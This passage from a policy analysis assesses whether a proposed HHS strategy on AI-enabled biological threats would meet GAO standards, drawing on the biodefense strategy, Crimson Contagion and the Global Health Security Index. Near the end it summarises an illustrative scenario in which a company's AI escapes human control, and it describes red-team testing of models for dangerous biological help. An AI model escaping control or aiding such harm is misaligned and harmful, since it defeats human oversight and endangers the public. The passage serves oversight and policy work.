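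1. Purpose, scope and method: why officials wrote the strategy, what it covers and how they produced it. The authors of the homeland security strategy set out four questions they wanted to answer and listed the people they had consulted. The authors of the strategy on weapons of mass destruction wrote only that the country must counter the threat "in all of its dimensions".
2. Problem and risk assessment: what the danger is, what causes it, where the country is vulnerable and how good the data are. The counterterrorism strategy had a section on the history of terrorism, how terrorist groups organize and the conditions they exploit. The authors of the National Security Strategy wrote that the enemy was no one regime, person, faith or set of ideas, and defined the problem no further.
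3. Goals and measures: the results officials want, the steps toward them, and the priorities, deadlines and measures that would show progress. The money laundering strategy gave two departments until April 2003 to study how terrorists might raise money online. But it also had more priorities than agencies could achieve in a reasonable time, and did not rank them.
4. Resources: what the strategy will cost, who will pay and where the money would reduce risk most. The cybersecurity strategy tied some of its requests, including a warning network for government operations centers, to the 2003 budget. The counterterrorism strategy did not discuss resources at all.
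5. Roles and coordination: who leads, who helps and who settles disputes. The strategy for protecting infrastructure had a chapter on this and often named a lead agency. The National Security Strategy gave many of its tasks simply to "the United States".
6. Integration and implementation: how the strategy fits with other strategies and with the plans of the agencies that must carry it out. The authors of the homeland security strategy explained how it complemented the National Security Strategy and acknowledged that agencies would need detailed plans of their own. The National Security Strategy did not explain its relationship to any of the other six.

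GAO rated each part of each strategy by whether it covered all, some or none of the required elements. Officials were much better at describing a threat than at committing to deadlines and spending. Four of the seven strategies fully covered the problem and its risks, but none fully covered goals and measures, resources, or implementation, and none included a cost estimate.

A strategy could earn the top mark by mentioning every element, "even if it lacks specificity and details". A low mark did not always indicate a fault, because GAO thought it reasonable for a very broad strategy to have fewer specifics, and presidential directives issued in December 2003 supplied some of the missing priorities and deadlines. GAO chose the six parts based on what laws, commissions and experts most often recommended. It did not test whether governments with better-scoring strategies coped better in emergencies.

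### The 2018 biodefense strategy

The closest precedent for an HHS strategy on AI is the National Biodefense Strategy. Congress ordered it in December 2016, and the White House issued it in September 2018 and made the HHS Secretary chair of the committee that would carry it out. GAO published its report on the strategy, also titled *National Biodefense Strategy*, on February 19, 2020, while state laboratories were struggling with the CDC's faulty COVID-19 tests.

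GAO credited the strategy with covering natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together. It also found that the strategy had a clear purpose, five goals and more than 240 activities, and that it gave the agencies a shared vocabulary. Each agency had to list all its biodefense programs so that a joint team based at HHS could look for gaps and duplication and advise on budgets.

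When the lists came in, the team had no written method for analyzing them and no guidance on how to count the laboratories, hospitals and other resources that belong to states and private companies. Officials were also unsure who would make decisions that crossed departmental lines. For example, nobody had established who could order money or staff moved from a department with spare laboratory capacity to one with too little.

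HHS agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations but carried out only one. In August 2020 the joint team finished a written procedure for setting priorities, which included a weighted vote among its members. In October 2022 the Biden administration issued a new biodefense strategy that put the White House in charge, and the team ceased to exist. GAO closed the other three recommendations as "no longer valid". In one of them, GAO had recommended a plan to staff the team, after many member agencies said they did not have enough people for the work.

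GAO's review was more useful for identifying problems than for getting them fixed. The auditors were right about what was missing, and HHS did not dispute it. But the department took six months to fix one problem, and a change of strategy ended its responsibility for the others before it had fixed them.

### Why HHS is on the High-Risk List

GAO keeps a High-Risk List of federal programs that are vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need a major overhaul. In January 2022, GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to the list in *COVID-19* (2022), citing problems that went back more than a decade.

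Before COVID-19, GAO had found similar failings in the responses to H1N1 influenza, Ebola, Zika and several hurricanes. GAO (2023) told Congress that HHS had not made clear who was responsible for what, or practiced those roles in exercises. HHS had also failed to build a network for tracking outbreaks in near real time, which the law had required since 2006, and had given the public unclear information about COVID-19 testing.

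By the time of the listing, GAO had made 115 recommendations to HHS on health emergencies. HHS had implemented 33 of them and 72 were outstanding, according to Healthcare IT News' *Congressional watchdog calls HHS approach to public health emergencies 'high risk'*. The delay is easier to excuse for the 49 outstanding recommendations that concerned COVID-19, which were at most two years old, than for the other 23. By May 2023, GAO had made 155 recommendations in total.

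Being on the list carries no immediate penalty, as the Associated Press (2022) explained, but it shows Congress which agencies to watch. GAO still cited the designation in a July 2026 report on disease surveillance.

A later finding shows why a list of duties may not be enough. HHS has legal authority to make an agreement to take operational control of other agencies' emergency medical teams and supplies. GAO reports that HHS has made no such agreement, mainly because its officials consider existing national guidance sufficient. They may be right that agencies can usually cooperate without one. But HHS is on GAO's High-Risk List because of problems with coordination, and an auditor who read only the statute would conclude that the department already had the authority it needed.

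### Seventeen assessments of AI risk

The government has already tried to assess AI threats across many agencies on a short deadline. Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave the nine agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, including HHS, 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. The assessments covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems and AI malfunctions, a broader subject than biological weapons. The agencies produced 17 assessments, which GAO checked for six things in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

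All 17 assessments identified how their sector used AI or might use it. Fifteen fully explained their method, and 16 proposed ways to reduce the risks. But only one addressed how likely any of the risks was, and none properly measured the level of risk, which depends on both the likelihood of an event and the harm it would do. Without measuring this, the agencies could not tell which protections mattered most. Ten assessments did not match their proposed protections to particular risks, and the other seven did so only in part. GAO did not reveal which agency wrote which assessment, so HHS's results are unknown.

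The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the lack of data on a quickly changing technology. Most had another good excuse, since they had followed the template the Department of Homeland Security gave them, which did not include likelihood.

Experts on AI-enabled attacks might honestly disagree about their likelihood by a factor of a hundred. A single figure would hide that disagreement, but an agency can give a range and explain what it does not know, as GAO's 2004 standard calls for when it mentions the quality of the data. Leaving likelihood out altogether makes a remote danger look the same as an imminent one.

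Homeland Security agreed to correct its guidance and expected to finish by March 31, 2025. That month Trump ordered a review of federal infrastructure policy, and the department paused the work. As of February 2026, GAO listed the recommendation as open, with a new completion date of March 31, 2027. If the department meets that date, the correction will come more than three years after the agencies submitted their first assessments.

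S. 501 would give HHS 180 days, twice as long as those agencies had, to cover one subject instead of a whole sector. But the bill doesn't require HHS to assess likelihood either.

### Counting activity or ability

A strategy also needs measures of progress, and the choice of measure can decide whether officials learn anything from them. Suppose the goal is that every state should be able to test patients for a new virus soon after it appears. Officials could track that goal in four ways:

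| Kind of measure | Example | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Money and staff for state laboratories | Whether they are well used |
| Output | Plans written, staff trained, test kits shipped | Whether the kits work |
| Capability | Days until every state has a working test, and how many samples it can process in a day | Whether doctors order the tests and officials act on the results |
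| Outcome | Infections and deaths prevented by finding cases early | How much of the benefit came from testing |

In February 2020, the rollout of the CDC's test showed the difference between an output and a capability. More than 100 public health laboratories had received the test, an impressive output, but only seven were using it.

Outcomes matter most, but officials can observe them only in a real outbreak, and even then they struggle to separate the effect of testing from everything else. Before an emergency, capability is the most useful thing to measure, but it is harder to measure than inputs and outputs, so agencies are tempted to measure those instead.

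HHS tracks activities but not capabilities in its two main preparedness programs, according to a February 2026 review by GAO. In fiscal 2024, the CDC gave health departments $654 million, and ASPR gave $240 million to prepare hospitals and other health care providers. Over five years, recipients must complete 34 activities under the CDC program and 29 under ASPR's, such as writing plans, training staff and holding exercises. HHS checks that they do, but it does not collect information on which places have the 19 capabilities it has defined for a well-prepared place, including large-scale laboratory testing and medical care for mass casualties.

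Until 2024, recipients had to rate their own capabilities every year. The two agencies dropped this requirement to reduce paperwork, and CDC officials added that capabilities are difficult to compare because different places face different threats. Both problems are real, but the choice of measure may be changing what people prepare for. Officials in three of the eight places that GAO studied said that scarce money would go to the required activities, which could leave some of the capabilities neglected.

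The Federal Emergency Management Agency asks the places it funds to report on their capabilities each year. Self-reported figures can overstate those capabilities, so HHS should compare them with the reviews that recipients already have to submit after exercises and real emergencies. GAO suggested using those reviews too. HHS accepted all five recommendations in GAO's report, and GAO marked the two on measuring capabilities as priorities. GAO listed all five as open while it waited for a progress report from HHS, due in summer 2026.

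### How S. 501 scores

GAO designed its six tests for finished strategies, but they can also show how much a bill would require of a strategy. The table applies GAO's marking rule to the U.S. Senate text of S. 501. HHS could do more than the bill required.

| Test | What HHS would have to include | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and method | The purpose and the threats covered, but no explanation of how HHS reached its conclusions | Partly met |
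| Problem and risk assessment | Two named risks and a list of gaps, but no estimate of likelihood or harm | Partly met |
| Goals and measures | Goals and metrics, but no priorities, deadlines or progress reports | Partly met |
| Resources | Nothing | Unmet |
| Roles and coordination | The Secretary's duties, but not those of other agencies | Partly met |
| Integration and implementation | Nothing specific | Unmet |

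The last result is debatable, because HHS would have to propose ways to close the gaps it found. But the bill does not require HHS to explain how the AI strategy would fit with the national biodefense and health security strategies or with state plans, or who would carry out its proposals.

The two unmet tests are among the three that none of the strategies fully met in 2004. Omitting resources is the more serious problem, because Congress would receive a list of gaps without learning what it would cost to close them. The sponsors could add a sentence requiring cost estimates, but that might not be enough. The law behind the money laundering strategy called for three years of program projections and budget priorities, yet GAO found no estimate of what the strategy would cost to carry out.

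The bill is better on goals and measures than many of the strategies GAO reviewed, because it requires metrics. But it does not specify what kind, so HHS could satisfy it by counting plans and training sessions, as it does in its grant programs.

The examples of good practice in GAO's 2004 standard also include no date for revising a strategy, which matters a great deal for AI. HHS could meet all of GAO's tests with a document that newer models made obsolete within a year, and S. 501 would not require another. The 2018 biodefense strategy came with an instruction to review it every two years, though even that would be slow for AI.

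### A good score and a failed response

No document review would have caught the faults in the first COVID-19 tests. GAO's February 2020 biodefense review correctly identified confusion over who was responsible for decisions involving several agencies, and this confusion also hampered the testing effort. But the CDC's test kits failed because of contaminated ingredients and a badly designed probe, so officials could have addressed all of GAO's criticisms and still shipped faulty kits.

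A strategy can also pass a review on paper because it is specific, even if it is wrong. The Alaskan oil-spill plans that Lee Clarke called "fantasy documents" would have done well on goals and measures because their targets were precise, though unrealistic.

In 2004, GAO described national strategies as "starting points" and said that their value would depend on how agencies carried them out. To find out whether a plan works, agencies have to try it and then study what went wrong. They already hold joint exercises for biological threats, but GAO found that they do not routinely work together to monitor the results.

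## Testing preparedness with exercises, indices and real emergencies

Two assessments of American preparedness in 2019 gave very different results. In August, an exercise called Crimson Contagion showed that HHS lacked the power and money to lead the response to a severe pandemic. In October, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries. COVID-19 arrived within months and tested both assessments. The exercise better predicted what went wrong, but officials had fixed almost nothing by the time the pandemic began.

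### How officials run an exercise

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented emergency. A facilitator describes the situation, asks what each agency would do, and then adds complications. These exercises are cheap, usually take a day or less, and are useful for exposing disagreements about who is responsible for what. But they don't test whether agencies can do what their officials say they would, such as ship test kits on a given day.

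In a full-scale exercise, people physically carry out the response. Ambulances carry volunteers who pretend to be patients, and staff set up real clinics. A functional exercise, such as Crimson Contagion, falls between a tabletop discussion and a full-scale exercise. Emergency operations centers open and their staff make decisions and send requests in real time, but the patients and supplies exist only on paper.

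The federal government has published guidance on exercises since 2002, including DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2007). Planners first choose what to test, such as the distribution of scarce medicine. They then write a scenario that requires it and a timed list of messages for controllers to send to the players. Evaluators watch and take notes.

Players and evaluators discuss what happened as soon as the exercise ends. The evaluators then compare the players' decisions with the written plans, and the organizers produce an after-action report. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the report should record strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions. The agencies then carry out the corrective actions, which are easiest to track if each specifies one person, one task and a date. The next exercise can test whether the actions worked.

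The quality of after-action reviews varies. The National Academies note that there is no standard method for conducting them, and that worries about liability can discourage honest ones.

### Crimson Contagion

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists participants that included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations, 74 local health departments or regional groups, 87 hospitals, and more than 100 private organizations. The participants had held two tabletop exercises and a seminar earlier in the year. More than 35 emergency centers opened for the main exercise, which ran from August 13 to 16. A control team in Washington ran it, and another team played the parts of states, agencies, and companies that had not joined.

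In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of H7N9 bird flu in China and spread it around the world as they flew home. Doctors found the first US case in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days later, after HHS had declared a public health emergency. The vaccine in the federal stockpile did not match the new strain, though it could serve as a first dose. Forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

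The most serious problem was legal. A presidential directive allowed HHS to lead the response but gave it no way to assign work to other departments. In a hurricane, FEMA can assign that work and pay for it from the Disaster Relief Fund, but participants were unsure whether the law allowed this in a pandemic. Some officials thought HHS was in charge of everything, while others thought it led only the medical response and FEMA led the rest. The two agencies sent the National Security Council briefings that contained different information.

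Money was almost as serious a problem. Participants estimated that making vaccines would cost $6.2 billion, and HHS concluded that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. It would have to request the money from Congress, a process that often takes two months or more. Any delay would let other countries buy scarce supplies first, and American factories could not make enough masks, needles or syringes to fill the gap.

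Many of the other problems were administrative. States had no standard form for requesting supplies, so they wrote out their requests in long prose. When nobody acknowledged the requests, some states sent them again, and officials had to sort out the duplicates. HHS and FEMA used computer systems that could not exchange data, so staff retyped requests. On the first day, New England officials asked how to ration care if hospitals ran out of equipment, and they still had no answer when the exercise ended.

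HHS acknowledged that the exercise itself had caused some of the confusion. For example, participants struggled to tell which of the many conference calls to join, but in a real pandemic they would probably have settled that by day 47. The CDC also did not use all the systems it normally uses to share information.

### What returned in 2020

Several of these problems reappeared within months, according to interviews and earlier audits in GAO's *Biodefense* (2021).

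| Problem in the exercise | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Officials disagreed about whether HHS or FEMA was in charge | HHS led at first, and FEMA took over in March |
| The country could not make or import enough medical supplies | States' needs quickly exceeded the national stockpile |
| States had trouble requesting supplies | Officials in two states said that getting stockpile supplies did not work as they had practiced |
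| States did not know where to send or find information | All ten states in GAO's sample reported problems with information |

The exercise also missed some problems. Its planners assumed that FEMA would not lead the response, because the disaster law does not list pandemics as major disasters. The exercise did not cover bringing Americans home from abroad. When the first flight from Wuhan landed, HHS agencies were unsure which of them was in charge at the quarantine site.

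The exercise's most serious omission was the first 47 days of the outbreak. The COVID-19 pandemic reached the same point on March 7, 2020, after the CDC's faulty test had already held up testing for most of February. None of HHS's key findings from the exercise concerned developing a test. Starting late made sense for an exercise about managing a large outbreak, but it meant that officials never practiced the early stage, where the COVID-19 response first failed.

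### Why finding the problems changed so little

HHS finished its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) in October and the final version in January 2020, the month of the first US COVID-19 case. HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that they had been unable to fix the problems before the response began.

That is a fair excuse for problems the exercise had just discovered, but many of the problems it found were old. GAO counted 74 biological exercises between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department or agency. It studied 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks from that period and found 155 problems that affected more than one department. About two-thirds concerned coordination or information sharing.

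The earlier exercises had also neglected supplies. GAO found 28 exercises whose reports clearly stated which abilities were tested. None listed supply chain security, and only four exercises and one series listed logistics. For some of the 74 exercises, agencies had never written a report or could not find one.

Another reason is that HHS could not make the most important changes itself. It wanted Congress to consider a $10 billion emergency fund and the White House to clarify who leads the response in a pandemic. Officials at four departments told GAO that nothing ensured agencies acted on findings involving more than one department. Public health groups added that lessons were often not passed from one administration to the next.

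HHS could have made its recommendations easier to enforce. In many of them, it asks an agency to "consider" doing something, and the report has no improvement plan that assigns each task to an official with a deadline. HHS also limited the report to people who needed to know its contents, so few outsiders could press for the changes before the pandemic began. HHS released the final version in September 2020, after a records request.

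In 2021 GAO recommended that the joint biodefense team study the results of exercises, look for common causes and say which agency should deal with each. GAO closed all 16 of that report's recommendations after the 2022 strategy abolished the team. Chris Currie of GAO told Federal News Network that nobody had carried out a comprehensive review of the government's response to COVID-19.

In April 2024 GAO reported that HHS had no department-wide program for learning from emergencies, although some of its agencies had their own. By January 2026 HHS had written procedures for such a program, which includes states and other outside partners. GAO is waiting for a report from a real emergency response or an exercise before deciding whether the program works.

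### Exercises on AI emergencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran a tabletop exercise in June 2024 in which more than 50 experts from government and industry worked through a cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA held another exercise that September and published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. The playbook could help after an attack on an AI company's computers, but it does not cover what HHS should do if someone uses an AI model to help make a biological virus.

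Researchers have also proposed scenarios for AI emergencies, including biological ones. In Georgetown Security Studies Review, Wasil suggested a drill in which a whistleblower reports that a new technique lets people use a released model to develop a biological weapon. Officials would have little time to act before the technique spread. He noted that the law already makes drills part of the White House pandemic office's work, so the office could add AI scenarios to them.

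Wasil and colleagues also imagined a company whose AI speeds up its own research tenfold and eventually escapes human control. Some employees see the danger but do not know which official to call. The researchers worked through this case on paper, without officials playing the parts, and called their scenarios "merely illustrative". They listed five assumptions behind the scenarios, including that AI could advance faster than methods of controlling it. They wrote that some of the threats would be considerably less likely if all five were false.

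An invented scenario can be good evidence of a gap in a plan, even if the event in it never happens. HHS lacked the power to assign work to other departments, for example, whether or not the H7N9 outbreak imagined in Crimson Contagion ever occurred. Similarly, if an AI company's employee does not know whom to call in an emergency, officials can confirm and fix that without agreeing on how likely the emergency is. But a scenario is not evidence that the event will happen. The 586,000 deaths in Crimson Contagion were an assumption, and a vivid story can make a remote danger seem likely.

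Success in an exercise is weaker evidence about preparedness than failure. Players usually know the date in advance, nobody is frightened, and the planners decide what goes wrong. If officials cannot agree on who is in charge under those conditions, they are unlikely to do better in a crisis. But the exercise itself causes some failures, as HHS found with its conference calls, so evaluators have to check the cause before recommending a fix.

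HHS could design a useful AI exercise around its lack of early warning. Controllers would tell the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, about a banned user and tell an FBI field office about a suspicious DNA order from the same person, without telling either office about the other report. Evaluators would count the hours until ASPR, the HHS office that coordinates the medical response, had heard about both. Unlike Crimson Contagion, this exercise would begin before anyone was ill.

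### How the Global Health Security Index works

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security created the Index to compare countries' ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It has 140 questions, divided into six categories, 34 indicators and 85 sub-indicators, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, a study of African countries. The categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and political and economic risks.

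Researchers answer the questions from public information, and each indicator has a weight. Immunization makes up 19.5 percent of the prevention score, so a country that scored 80 out of 100 for immunization would get 15.6 points toward its prevention score. Practicing response plans makes up 13.7 percent of the response score. The Index then combines the category scores into a total out of 100. The United States scored 83.5 in 2019.

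Strengths can hide weaknesses in such a total. Suppose a country scores 90 for its laboratories and 10 for its ability to get tests to them. The ordinary average is 50, but the country may be unable to test anyone. A geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 30 because it penalizes a very low score more heavily. Chang and McAleer (2020), in *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19*, explored versions of the Index that use different kinds of average. None of these versions could have included the CDC's faulty test, which did not yet exist when researchers scored the United States.

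### Did better scores mean fewer deaths?

Early studies suggested that the Index was useless or even misleading as a predictor of COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a weak positive correlation (0.31) between countries' scores and their reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. Most published tests of the Index against COVID-19 reached a similar conclusion, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

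The result depended partly on when researchers measured it. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) studied the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52, so higher-scoring countries again tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates. One likely reason is that the virus first reached rich countries with many international travelers, which also tend to have high scores. But Goldschmidt's sample was small, and richer countries also got vaccines sooner.

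Reported deaths are also a poor measure, because a well-prepared country is better at counting them. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million to COVID-19, and one records 90 percent of the deaths while the other records 30 percent. The first will seem to have done three times as badly. Age causes a similar distortion, since the disease was far more dangerous to old people and richer countries have more of them.

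*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusted for both problems by comparing countries at the same number of days after their first reported case and allowing for differences in income. The table shows how the death rate changed with each 10 percent increase in the Index score. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 0.90 means about 10 percent fewer deaths.

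| Death rate after 300 days | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Adjusted for missing deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Adjusted for missing deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The relationship was stronger after 100 days, when the fully adjusted ratio was 0.84 (range 0.75 to 0.95). This is reasonable evidence that the early studies were wrong to dismiss the Index, but it does not prove that preparedness saved lives. The range after 300 days extends to no effect, and researchers have to estimate each country's unrecorded deaths. Countries that prepare well may also differ in other ways, such as how much people trust their government.

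The Index can be badly wrong about one country even if it is right on average. The United States had the highest score and lost more than a million people to COVID-19. The Index is therefore more useful to an organization deciding which countries need help than to Congress judging whether HHS is ready.

### What officials could measure more often

Waiting for an attack to test an AI strategy would be an even weaker method than studying COVID-19. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 percent a year and a good strategy would halve it. The chance of going ten years without an attack would be about 90 percent without the strategy and about 95 percent with it, so Congress would learn almost nothing from a decade without one. If an attack did happen, it would be a single case, and the result might be due to luck.

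Officials can learn more by testing the parts of a response that they can repeat, such as detecting an outbreak. Outbreaks of familiar diseases like measles happen every year, and investigators can often work out afterward when each began and therefore how long it took to detect. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to write detection deadlines into law. Comparisons of detection speed need care, though, because it can partly reflect exposure. In early 2020, countries more likely to receive infected travelers from China found their first case sooner.

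The time to a working test is also easy to measure. In 2020, replacement kits reached the states 49 days after China published the virus's genome. Each year, HHS could give laboratories the genome of an unfamiliar but harmless virus without warning and count the days until most state laboratories could correctly identify it in unlabeled samples. An unfamiliar virus would measure preparedness more fairly than influenza, which laboratories know well.

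DNA screening can be tested many more times. Inspectors can place orders that a seller should refuse, without revealing who they are, and count how many the seller fills. If a seller stops all of 10 test orders, it might still miss about a quarter of such orders in the long run. If it stops all of 100, its long-run miss rate is probably below 3 percent. Inspectors should vary the orders so that sellers don't learn to recognize the test, and record how long sellers delay harmless orders from real laboratories.

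Outside experts can test AI models in much the same way, by spending a fixed number of hours trying to get dangerous biological help from each new model and reporting how often they succeed. The trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which most beginners reported little trouble with the safeguards, gives a rough starting point. A result applies only to the version tested, so testers would have to repeat the test after major updates. They should also count how often the model refuses legitimate questions from scientists, because a company could otherwise pass by blocking almost everything about biology.
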